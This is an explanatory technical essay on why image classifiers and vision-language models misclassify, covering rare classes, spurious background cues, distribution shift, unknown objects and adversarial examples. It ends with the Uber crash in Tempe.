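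People can't read radio reflections, so human performance can't show whether the sensor captures the difference between a bottle and a gun. To test this, engineers could have the same volunteers walk through the same doorway hundreds of times, sometimes with a bottle and sometimes with an unloaded gun. They would then train classifiers on some of the volunteers and test them on the others. If every classifier failed even under these steady conditions, that would be strong evidence that the sensor doesn't capture the difference. If one succeeded, the environment would be the more likely cause of the confusion.

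The district will get its money back, and the school still uses its older OpenGate walk-through detectors. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district was buying more OpenGate detectors for its five elementary schools for $121,000, so it had another sensor to choose. Calling Wi-AI's false alarms avoidable would also require knowing how often OpenGate stops the same students for the same bottles.

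### Too few examples of the rarer class

A model can receive a detail and still not use it if few training examples show what the detail means. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class appeared in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The model correctly classified 82.7% of photographs from classes mentioned more than 10,000 times and 3.0% of photographs from classes mentioned fewer than 10 times.

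Two further results suggest that rare classes are not simply harder to recognise. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder, and CLIP's own accuracy on these classes did not correlate with their frequency. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA further on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the strong link between frequency and accuracy disappeared.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on birds. On yes-or-no questions, LLaVA's accuracy ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others, worse than guessing. After further training on a set in which every species appeared equally often, it did well on all of them. The bird names had been almost absent from LLaVA's image training data, so the uneven accuracy probably came from the text its language model was trained on.

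More photographs of the rare class are the most direct remedy, but they may be expensive or impossible to get. Logit adjustment changes the scores instead (a logit is a raw score before softmax). By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image x is proportional to p(x | y) × π_y, where π_y is the share of class y in the training set. A classifier that learns from eight pedestrians for every cyclist therefore builds a preference for pedestrians into its scores. Logit adjustment removes that preference by choosing the class with the highest value of

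s_y − τ log π_y,

where s_y is the raw score and τ sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. With eight times as many pedestrians, the correction moves the comparison by log 8 = 2.08 in favour of the cyclist. A lead of 1.5 for "pedestrian" becomes a deficit of 0.58, and the system reports a cyclist.

Engineers can also build the adjustment into training. They add τ log π_k to every raw score inside the softmax, so the loss for an image of class y becomes

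−log [exp(s_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k + τ log π_k)].

The added term accounts for how common each class is, so the raw scores don't need to reflect it. In use, the system drops the term and picks the class with the highest raw score.

In an idealised case, the only useful measurement averages 0 for pedestrians and 2 for cyclists, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the training set has eight pedestrians per cyclist, the most accurate classifier for that mix finds 98% of the pedestrians but only 48% of the cyclists. Logit adjustment moves the boundary to the midpoint between the two averages, and the classifier then finds 84% of each. On a street with the same mix as the training set, overall accuracy drops from 92% to 84% because pedestrians far outnumber cyclists.

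That trade makes sense if missing a cyclist is much worse than misreporting a pedestrian, or if the system will work where cyclists are more common. In the second case, engineers take each class's raw score, subtract the logarithm of its training share, and add the logarithm of its share in the new place. The adjustment can't reduce the overlap between the two groups, so 16% of each class stay on the wrong side of the boundary. It also depends on reliable raw scores, and the scores may not be reliable for a class with five training photographs.

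### Near misses and gross errors

The usual training loss doesn't penalise dangerous mistakes more than harmless ones, because it ignores which wrong class gets the probability not given to the correct one. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports a destroying angel, a deadly mushroom, as an edible white button mushroom. If a classifier gives the correct name a probability of 0.7, the loss is the same whether the other 0.3 goes to the edible mushroom or to another deadly one.

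A cost-weighted loss treats these two cases differently. Engineers write a table C(y, k) with the cost of reporting class k when the truth is y, and add the expected cost to the loss:

loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_k C(y, k) p_k,

where λ sets how much the costs count. If calling a deadly mushroom edible costs 10, confusing two deadly ones costs nothing and λ is 1, the first mistake adds 3 to the loss and the second adds 0. Training then pushes probability away from the dangerous answer first. The table need not be symmetrical, since throwing away an edible mushroom does little harm.

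Hierarchical training uses a family tree of classes in place of a table of costs. The probability of "tern" is the sum of the probabilities of all tern species, and the loss becomes

−log p_species − λ log p_genus.

Two models might both assign a probability of 0.3 to the correct species, Forster's tern. The first assigns most of the remaining probability to the common tern, so its total for terns is 0.9. The second assigns most of it to a pipit, so its total for terns is 0.4. The ordinary loss is 1.20 for both, but the added term is 0.11 for the first and 0.92 for the second. Other versions, which Anderson and colleagues list among existing approaches, change the training target, for example to 0.9 for the correct species and 0.1 for its relatives.

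These methods mainly reduce gross errors. They add no information about how to tell one tern from another, and a training target that assigns some probability to the wrong tern may even make the two harder to distinguish. Strong classifiers also have fewer gross errors to remove, since most of their remaining mistakes on ImageNet are between similar classes. The methods are more useful when classes are grouped by what people will do with the answer, as with edible and deadly mushrooms.

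Small published gains from a new loss or architecture deserve some suspicion. New methods often improve on their predecessors by tenths of a percentage point, and a better training recipe can easily account for that much. When Anderson and colleagues gave six methods the same pretraining and training settings, an older method, WSDAN, beat more recent ones.

### Captions that never name the difference

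CLIP and similar models learn from image captions, many of which are less specific than the images. If photographs of two kinds of tern are both captioned "a tern over the sea", training pulls both images towards the same text, and nothing in those examples rewards the model for distinguishing the two birds. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found pairs of visibly different images that CLIP's encoder often fails to distinguish.

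Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the relevant classes, is the standard remedy. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* reports results for a large version of CLIP and for SigLIP, a later model of the same kind.

| Dataset | CLIP before | CLIP after fine-tuning | SigLIP before | SigLIP after fine-tuning |
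|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 62.0% | 85.4% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| NABirds | 53.4% | 85.4% | 50.8% | 77.3% |
| Dogs | 60.7% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 86.1% |
| Aircraft | 35.3% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| Cars | 73.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% | 96.0% |

Without fine-tuning, SigLIP named the right car 95.1% of the time but the right aircraft only 21.3% of the time, probably because web captions name car models far more often than aircraft variants. Fine-tuning raised aircraft accuracy to 87.4%, so anyone with labelled photographs could have avoided most of the aircraft errors.

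Vision-language models can lose the difference between similar classes at another step. In LLaVA, a small connecting network, trained on captioned images, translates the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Yu and colleagues tested the features before and after this step with a linear probe, a simple final layer trained to name the classes while the features stay fixed. A high score means the features contain the distinction. On CUB, the score fell from 79.8% before the connecting network to 73.2% after it, and the average drop over five datasets was 3.4 points.

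Retraining the connecting network on captions that named the exact class recovered 2.6 of the 3.1 points lost on dogs but only 1.9 of the 6.6 lost on CUB. Long, detailed captions recovered less than captions with the class name. The finished models improved by about one point or less, so vague captions at this stage explain only a small part of the problem.

A larger part of the confusion arises because models often don't link the differences their features encode to the right class names. On a set of aerial images, a linear probe on LLaVA's features was right 94.8% of the time, but LLaVA itself answered 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern on ImageNet, where a probe of LLaVA-1.5's last layer was right 77.1% of the time and the model's own answers were right 22.8% of the time. Scoring every class name separately raised the model's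 accuracy to 47.6% with the best of several scoring methods.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning only the connecting network, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 85.7%, slightly above the 85.2% of the fine-tuned CLIP encoder. On 102 kinds of flower, it rose from 5.9% to 97.6%. Ordinary captions that included the flower's name worked almost as well (92.0%), so the training data must contain the name but don't have to be written as a classification exercise.

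Fine-tuning on one task can damage others. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on ImageNet alone, its score on questions about the same objects, such as where an animal comes from, fell from 38.0% to 30.6%. Mixing in the model's original training data raised that score to 49.8%, and ImageNet accuracy was still 84.4%. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning InternVL on fine-grained data after its other training halved its score on questions about charts, whereas mixing the fine-grained and other data in equal parts from the start preserved nearly all of it.

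Ghosh and colleagues built a series of models on LLaVA's design to measure what each part of a vision-language model contributes. They tested the models on photographs of flowers, pets, food and ImageNet objects. Each question had five options, and the four wrong ones were the names that a separate CLIP model scored as most similar to the image.

| Change, each added to the ones above | Fine-grained accuracy | Accuracy on general questions |
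|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the connecting network on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Use a stronger language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Use a stronger image encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Train the language model on the captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |

The last two changes helped fine-grained accuracy much more than general accuracy. A company that chooses a model by its score on general questions could therefore end up with a poor classifier. Two of the existing models that Ghosh and colleagues tested had almost the same general score, but their fine-grained scores were 77.3% and 58.1%.

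Qwen2-VL, which uses the same stronger encoder, reached 87.9%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to Qwen2-VL's training on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments and similar units), compared with a few hundred million in their own experiments. Qwen2-VL still scored 4.6 points lower than its image encoder alone.

A larger encoder or training set helps less by itself. Yu and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, and found that the two increases in size brought average gains of 0.6 and 0.3 points. An encoder trained on over 2 billion samples from the web did no better on fine-grained classes than DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images.

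Specialised classifiers were still more accurate than vision-language models in 2026. Yu and colleagues reported 95.4% accuracy for the best purpose-built aircraft model and 66.2% for a fine-tuned vision-language model that had to write out the name. For food, the scores were much closer, at 98.6% and 95.3%. EVA-02 also scored well above GPT-5.4 on Volkov and colleagues' corrected ImageNet labels. Part of that gap reflects EVA-02's training on ImageNet, and part may already be out of date because GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model.

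### Easy questions that the best models still miss

Newer models do much better on everyday pictures but remain unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, some in text only and some with an image. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries.

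The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a group of question variants counted as correct only if the model got every variant right on all four runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra led on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, a share that depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. Extra reasoning before answering helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, probably because reasoning works on what the image encoder has passed on. If the encoder's output is nearly the same for a mug with faint steam and a mug without, a longer chain of thought can't recover the difference. The test allowed no outside tools, so it doesn't measure how much zooming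 in on each mug would help.

Some errors that look like failures of perception come from ambiguous questions. In the mug question, for instance, people might disagree about which mugs count as being at the front. When Su and colleagues prepared HumanSightBench, they found that many errors in their pilot came from underspecified questions, and they rewrote these until independent annotators agreed on what was being asked. Anyone who tests a classifier with written questions should do the same before attributing errors to the encoder.

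The errors cluster in certain groups of questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers in a group right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16), but the actual figure was 86%. When one success in four tries was enough, the five best models scored 100%, so they could answer the difficult questions, though not every time.

### Combining several models

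An ensemble can reduce intermittent errors. It runs several models, or one model several times, and combines the answers. If three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong at most 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller, and running three classifiers takes three times the computation.

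A vote can't correct the errors on the 2.7% of CUB photographs that all 30 of Anderson and colleagues' models got wrong, but averaging the models' probabilities sometimes can. Suppose three models each give the correct species a probability of 0.4, and each gives 0.5 to a different wrong one. All three are wrong, but the correct species has the highest average because no wrong species averages more than about 0.2. If all three prefer the same wrong species, as they probably would for the two terns, that species will also have the highest average.

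An ensemble therefore works best when its members have learned different things. Most of the vision-language models that Ghosh and colleagues examined use the same CLIP image encoder, so combining them would do little to recover a detail that this encoder drops. Adding a model with a different encoder, such as DINOv2, or a model fine-tuned on the confused pair is more likely to separate the terns.

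## Misleading cues, unfamiliar conditions and altered inputs

Engineers usually train a model on part of an image collection and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same cameras and places, so they contain the same coincidences. If most cyclists in the collection ride on cycle paths, a model that has learned to recognise cycle paths instead of cyclists will pass the test but miss cyclists on streets without cycle paths.

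### A background that is right 95% of the time

The cycle path is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right class in the training data but doesn't define that class. Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. It combines bird photographs from CUB with backgrounds from another collection (*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, 2025). Most training pictures show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and 5% are exceptions, according to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025).

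Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, half of each class, and the background matches the bird in 950. A model that looks only at the background, and gives the matching class a probability of 0.95, has an average loss of

−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.20,

compared with 0.69 for guessing. The background alone removes 71% of the loss before the model has learned anything about birds.

Suppose the model also learns to judge the bird's shape, and this judgement is right 90% of the time whatever the background. The best way to combine two independent cues is to add their log odds. The background contributes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the shape contributes log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, so the most accurate classifier for these pictures follows the background whenever the two disagree. It is right 95% of the time but misclassifies every waterbird on land. Where birds and backgrounds are unrelated,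 its accuracy drops to 50%, while shape alone would give 90%.

Once shape gives the right answer more than 95% of the time, it is more accurate than the background, so a model that recognises birds well gains less from using the background. But the background rule gives the wrong answer on only 50 of the 1,000 pictures, and a large network can memorise those individually.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

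Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. Researchers therefore group the test images by combination of class and cue and report the lowest group accuracy, called the worst-group accuracy. The classifier that follows the background has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured worst-group accuracy for 194 CLIP-style models without further training. In one test, CelebA, the models classify whether a celebrity has blond hair. The misleading cue is gender, because few of the blond people in the set are men. In the other test, UrbanCars, the models classify whether a picture shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup. The test's makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a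 traffic light or a cow, so the combinations of car, background and object form eight groups.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (SO400M) | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| CLIP design trained on MetaCLIP2 data (bigG) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

The first and last models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group differs by 55 percentage points. A score of 31.2% is lower than guessing would give. That low score may partly come from a general bias toward one kind of car name, which would lower a group's accuracy even without a shortcut.

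A larger model does not reliably help. In 26 comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model on average gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 points on the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars score rose in 12 of these comparisons and fell in 13, so the effect of size was more unpredictable than harmful. Smaller image patches were a safer choice. Models with 16-pixel patches scored an average of 6.8 points higher on the worst UrbanCars group than models with 32-pixel patches.

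Training data seem to matter more than size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. These results don't justify Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that filtering accounts for the whole difference, because the models also differed in design, and models trained on DFN-2B, another filtered set, averaged only 62.8%.

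### Balancing the groups

The most direct remedy is to make the cue useless during training. If all four Waterbirds groups count equally, the background matches the bird half the time, so its log odds are 0 and only the shape affects the answer. In the example, accuracy becomes 90% in every group, but average accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 90%.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It chooses the weights that minimise

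max over groups g of (average loss in group g),

so training can't improve its result by doing even better on waterbirds over water.

With another method, DFR, engineers train the network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally large. This works because ordinary training often produces features that describe the bird well, but the final layer gives too much weight to the features that describe the background. Retraining one layer takes very little computation.

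*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares Group DRO and DFR on a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 93.4% with Group DRO and 93.3% with DFR, and worst-group accuracy was 91.6% and 92.3%. On two harder benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 67.1% and 76.1% with Group DRO, and 72.8% and 87.3% with DFR. DFR, which takes less compute, therefore did at least as well, but neither method brought the worst group up to the average on the harder benchmarks.

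Both methods require someone to know which cue is misleading and to label it. They also need exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, there is nothing to balance, and last-layer retraining fails, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) points out. The paper's method, BAP, first trains a vision-language model to produce features that change little with the background. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even when each class always had the same background in training. BAP doesn't need exceptions because its designers decided in advance that backgrounds should not affect the classification.

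Nobody can list every cue in advance. With two classes, each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so ten cues produce 2,048 groups, many of which contain no pictures. Some methods try a more general way to steer the model towards the object. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) adds language to the training of an image model and reports that the model relied less on backgrounds in Waterbirds and less on hair colour in a set of faces.

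### New cameras, places and weather

Systems that rely on shortcuts can fail when used in a new place. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study of systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems appeared accurate but relied on features unrelated to the disease, and failed in new hospitals.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training inputs and those in use, can cause errors even when the model has not learned a shortcut. For example, snow may cover a cyclist's clothing, a new camera may render colours differently, or a lorry may lie on its side, so that the object itself looks unlike the training examples.

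ImageNet-X was an early large attempt to find out which differences matter most. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or texture. For each model, the researchers then calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / overall error rate.

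A Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified about a third of the photographs in which the object had an unusual texture, was partly hidden, or belonged to an unusual subcategory such as a rare breed. Its error rate on these photographs was 2.0 to 2.1 times its overall rate. It did better than its overall average when the main difference was pose or brightness. Across 2,200 models, the weak points were much the same whatever the architecture or training method.

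The models did well on pose because they had plenty of examples to learn from. Annotators noted a difference in pose for about 80% of the photographs, and pose varies just as much in the training set. ImageNet contains few overturned lorries, so this result is weak evidence of how well models recognise them. Wrong labels also affect the ratios. The factors with the most model errors were the ones where ImageNet's labels were least accurate.

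Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested augmentation, which alters the training images at random to make them more varied. Random cropping reduced the error ratio for unusual poses and partly visible objects but raised it for small objects. Random colour changes helped with unusual colours and dark pictures, but both they and blurring raised the ratio for pose. These increases may overstate the harm, because the ratio compares one factor with all errors and can rise for pose when the model makes fewer errors elsewhere.

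Changing the architecture can have a similar effect to augmentation. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a network built so that its features rotate with the image in 90-degree turns, so it doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. On dog photographs from a different country and different cameras, it beat an ordinary version by 15.3 points. On tissue slides from other hospitals, which have no natural "up", it led on nine of the ten slide collections, but by only 2.3 points on average across all ten.

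### How far large pretrained models have narrowed the gap

Several test sets use ImageNet's class names with different pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes four of them. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs collected in a similar way to the originals, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, ImageNet-R has other artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A has photographs that earlier ImageNet models misclassified. A fifth set, ObjectNet, also consists of deliberately difficult pictures.

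The table shows how encoders trained on much broader collections perform. Researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. The figures for the small and large versions of DINOv2 come from *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), and the rest come from *DINOv3* (2025).

| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
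| DINOv2, small | 81.2% | – | 40.2% | 53.4% | 34.1% | – |
| DINOv2, large | 86.3% | – | 59.4% | 74.6% | 71.4% | – |
| DINOv2, giant | 87.3% | 79.5% | 65.4% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 71.9% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

Accuracy rises by 7 points on ImageNet and by 53 points on ImageNet-A from the smallest encoder to DINOv3. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that accuracy on shifted images often rises with ordinary accuracy across 34 models trained on ImageNet, but in this comparison it rises much faster. Encoder size accounts for part of the improvement, since the three DINOv2 encoders learned from the same images.

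The gap on ImageNet-V2 has hardly changed, even though its images are ordinary photographs. It is 7.8 points for the giant DINOv2, 7.0 for DINOv3 and 7.7 for PEcore. Faulty labels may be part of the reason, since Volkov and colleagues found more doubtful labels in test sets derived from ImageNet than in ImageNet itself.

The large gains on drawings and renditions may not carry over to images that are rare on the web. Sketches, cartoons and toys are common there, so the training data of an encoder trained on web images probably includes many of them, even if ImageNet's training set has few. The same data may include no pictures from a thermal camera in a warehouse.

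Detectors have also improved. COCO-O tests detectors on the classes of COCO, a standard detection set, under six kinds of shift. On a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall, a detector built on DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, and one built on EVA-02 scored 65.4 and 63.7. The loss of accuracy under these shifts has almost disappeared. But DINOv3's encoder has 7 billion weights, too many for most small devices, and devices limited to models like the small DINOv2 still have most of the earlier loss.

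### Testing and adapting at the place of use

The easiest precaution is to test the system on pictures from the place where it will be used. If it is right on 160 of 200 labelled pictures from a new site, its accuracy there is 80%, give or take about 5.5 points, which is precise enough to reveal a fall from 95%. But 200 pictures are too few to show which kinds of picture the system often gets wrong, because a kind that makes up 5% of the pictures would contribute only about ten. Engineers therefore need to collect extra pictures of the cases they worry about, such as cyclists at night.

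Local tests also catch faults unrelated to learning. Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023), in *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, ran ImageNet classifiers on about 50 web photographs of each kind of cat. ResNet-50 recognised 90% of the Siamese cats, but several networks, including three versions of DenseNet, misclassified every photograph. The cause is probably an easily fixed software fault, such as feeding the networks pixel values on the wrong scale. Unfamiliar photographs can hardly explain a score of zero when a similar network recognised most of the same Siamese cats.

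If the test shows a real drop, the surest remedy is to label some of the local pictures and fine-tune the model, or at least its last layer, on them. Test-time adaptation is meant to work without labels. A simple version measures the average and spread of the model's features on the new pictures, then adjusts the features so that both match the training set.

The idealised case used earlier for rare classes, in which a measurement averages 0 for pedestrians and 2 for cyclists, shows when this works. With equally many of each, the boundary and the overall average are both 1. If a new camera adds 1 to every measurement, the overall average becomes 2. The software subtracts 1, and the classifier works as before. But the average would also be 2 if the camera were unchanged and the new site had only cyclists. Without labels, the software can't distinguish the two cases, so it would subtract 1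 again. That would put the average cyclist exactly on the boundary and raise the error rate for cyclists from 16% to 50%.

### Objects that are not on the list

A standard classifier has to choose one of its labels even when none fits, as with the horse at the junction, and its confidence score often doesn't show the problem. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, note that training teaches a classifier to distinguish object classes from each other, but not necessarily from things that aren't objects. In the idealised case with equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, a measurement of x puts the raw score for "cyclist" 2x − 2 above the score for "pedestrian". A typical cyclist, with x = 2, gets a "cyclist" probability of 0.88. If a rider on a horse produces x = 5, far outside anything in the training set, the probability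 rises to 0.9997 because the horse lies further from the boundary between the two classes.

Errors caused by a missing class are reducible, since the image may show a horse clearly even though the label set has no class for horses. For objects that are likely to appear, the obvious remedy is to add a class, which requires labelled examples. CLIP and similar models may need only the name of the new class, though each added name is also another possible wrong answer.

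No list of classes covers every object, so developers can also add a class named "other", as Uber did in its test car. Such a class is hard to train because its members have little in common. A model that has learned "other" from horses, prams and dustbins may still classify a wheelchair as a bicycle. Alternatively, the system can reject inputs that score as unfamiliar.

### Inputs altered on purpose

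An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to cause an error. Formally, it is x + δ, where δ is the permitted change that most raises the loss:

δ = the change that maximises L(x + δ, y), with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

Here x is the image, y its correct class and L the loss. Tests on ImageNet usually use ε = 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. People typically don't notice the difference.

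Changes this small can matter because an image contains so many numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has 150,528 of them. Suppose a class's raw score is a weighted sum of these values, with each value between 0 and 1 and each weight either plus or minus 0.001. If every value moves by 4/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which makes the class about ten times as probable relative to the other classes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.006. This is why a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate change.

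### Fragile patterns or crowded features

Researchers disagree about what these changes exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes exploit real patterns in the data. They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change to every image. They argue that many features are useful but not robust, and that models learn to use them because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

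To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a randomly chosen new class. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary model classified it as that class, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. Since the visible objects had nothing to do with the labels, most of what the network learned must have come from the tiny changes, so these must have contained patterns that real ships also have. In a stricter version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible objects would lead to wrong answers on the test pictures. The network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

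In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer the rival account that the problem lies in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates others. Normally only a few features are active and the effect is small, but an altered input can activate many at once, and the effects add up.

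Experiments on very small networks support this account. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to altered inputs more than tripled as features began to overlap. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the link in a network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and found that training such a network to resist altered inputs reduces the overlap. An indirect measure gave a consistent result in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. But nobody has a method for reducing overlap directly in a real network to test whether the vulnerability then disappears.

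Both accounts can explain the 63.3% result, so it doesn't show which is right. On the second account, the tiny changes activate combinations of useful features, which a new network can also learn from. Fragile patterns also don't explain every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, built adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing useful.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. When trained on altered inputs, the network dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones, which then overlapped less. The experiment made this outcome likely, since the weak signals were 30 times smaller than the strong ones and easy to drown out. The network was also built to reproduce lists of numbers, so the result may not apply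 to photographs.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, it minimises

average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y)].

For each training image, the program searches for the most harmful permitted change, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. If the search takes three steps, training needs roughly four times the usual computation.

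*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models defended in this way with ordinary ones. The best of the defended ImageNet models classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly and 62.1% under a standard set of attacks with ε at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255, the best model scores 93.6% and 75.3%. These models date from 2024, but they still led the main public ranking in July 2026. The figures apply only to changes within the limit, so they don't measure how the models would handle a sticker on a road sign.

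The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on them than ordinary models with the same architecture. Suppose an ordinary model has that 8.5-point advantage but misclassifies every altered image, while the defended model classifies 62.1% of them correctly. The defended model then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than roughly 12% of the inputs. Few bird identification apps or road cameras receive anywhere near that share of altered images. The defence is worthwhile at a lower share where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as at a security checkpoint.

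Defended models don't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two defended models confidently gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Seventeen defended models not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Each of the four models used to make the images agreed with people about half the time on the images designed around it, but this result is less informative because two models that always give opposite answers must average 50% agreement with people.

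### Whether better data would be enough

One view is that these failures come from a built-in limit of learning from correlations. A label names an object but doesn't specify what makes it that object. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, more such pictures can't separate the bird from the water, as in Young's example of training data from a single condition. Fragile patterns also fit this view, since ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from using them.

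Others blame the errors on poor data and testing. Their best evidence is that retraining only the last layer, which left nearly all of the network unchanged, brought accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to within a percentage point of the average. The gains on ImageNet-A also support this view, as does the fact that a few hundred labelled pictures from a new site can reveal a large drop in accuracy before anyone relies on the system.

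The second view is right about cues and sites that someone has identified, because the remedies are known and often require few resources, so the errors are avoidable. It is less convincing for cues that nobody has thought of, because balancing the groups requires knowing what they are, and larger models have not reliably helped. It is weakest for altered inputs. The best-defended ImageNet model still loses almost 17 points under attack, although people can easily recognise the objects, so those errors remain a limit of the method.

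The two views are closer than they seem, because better data help by breaking misleading correlations. An engineer who photographs waterbirds on land already knows that a bird's background doesn't determine its species, and training on the new pictures teaches the model the same thing.

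## When the surrounding software turns a wrong label into harm

A wrong label does no harm until other software acts on it. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian makes no difference if the car brakes for both, but it can make the car's software predict the wrong path if it treats cyclists as riding along their lane and pedestrians as crossing it. The best-documented example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

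### From a label to a predicted path

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

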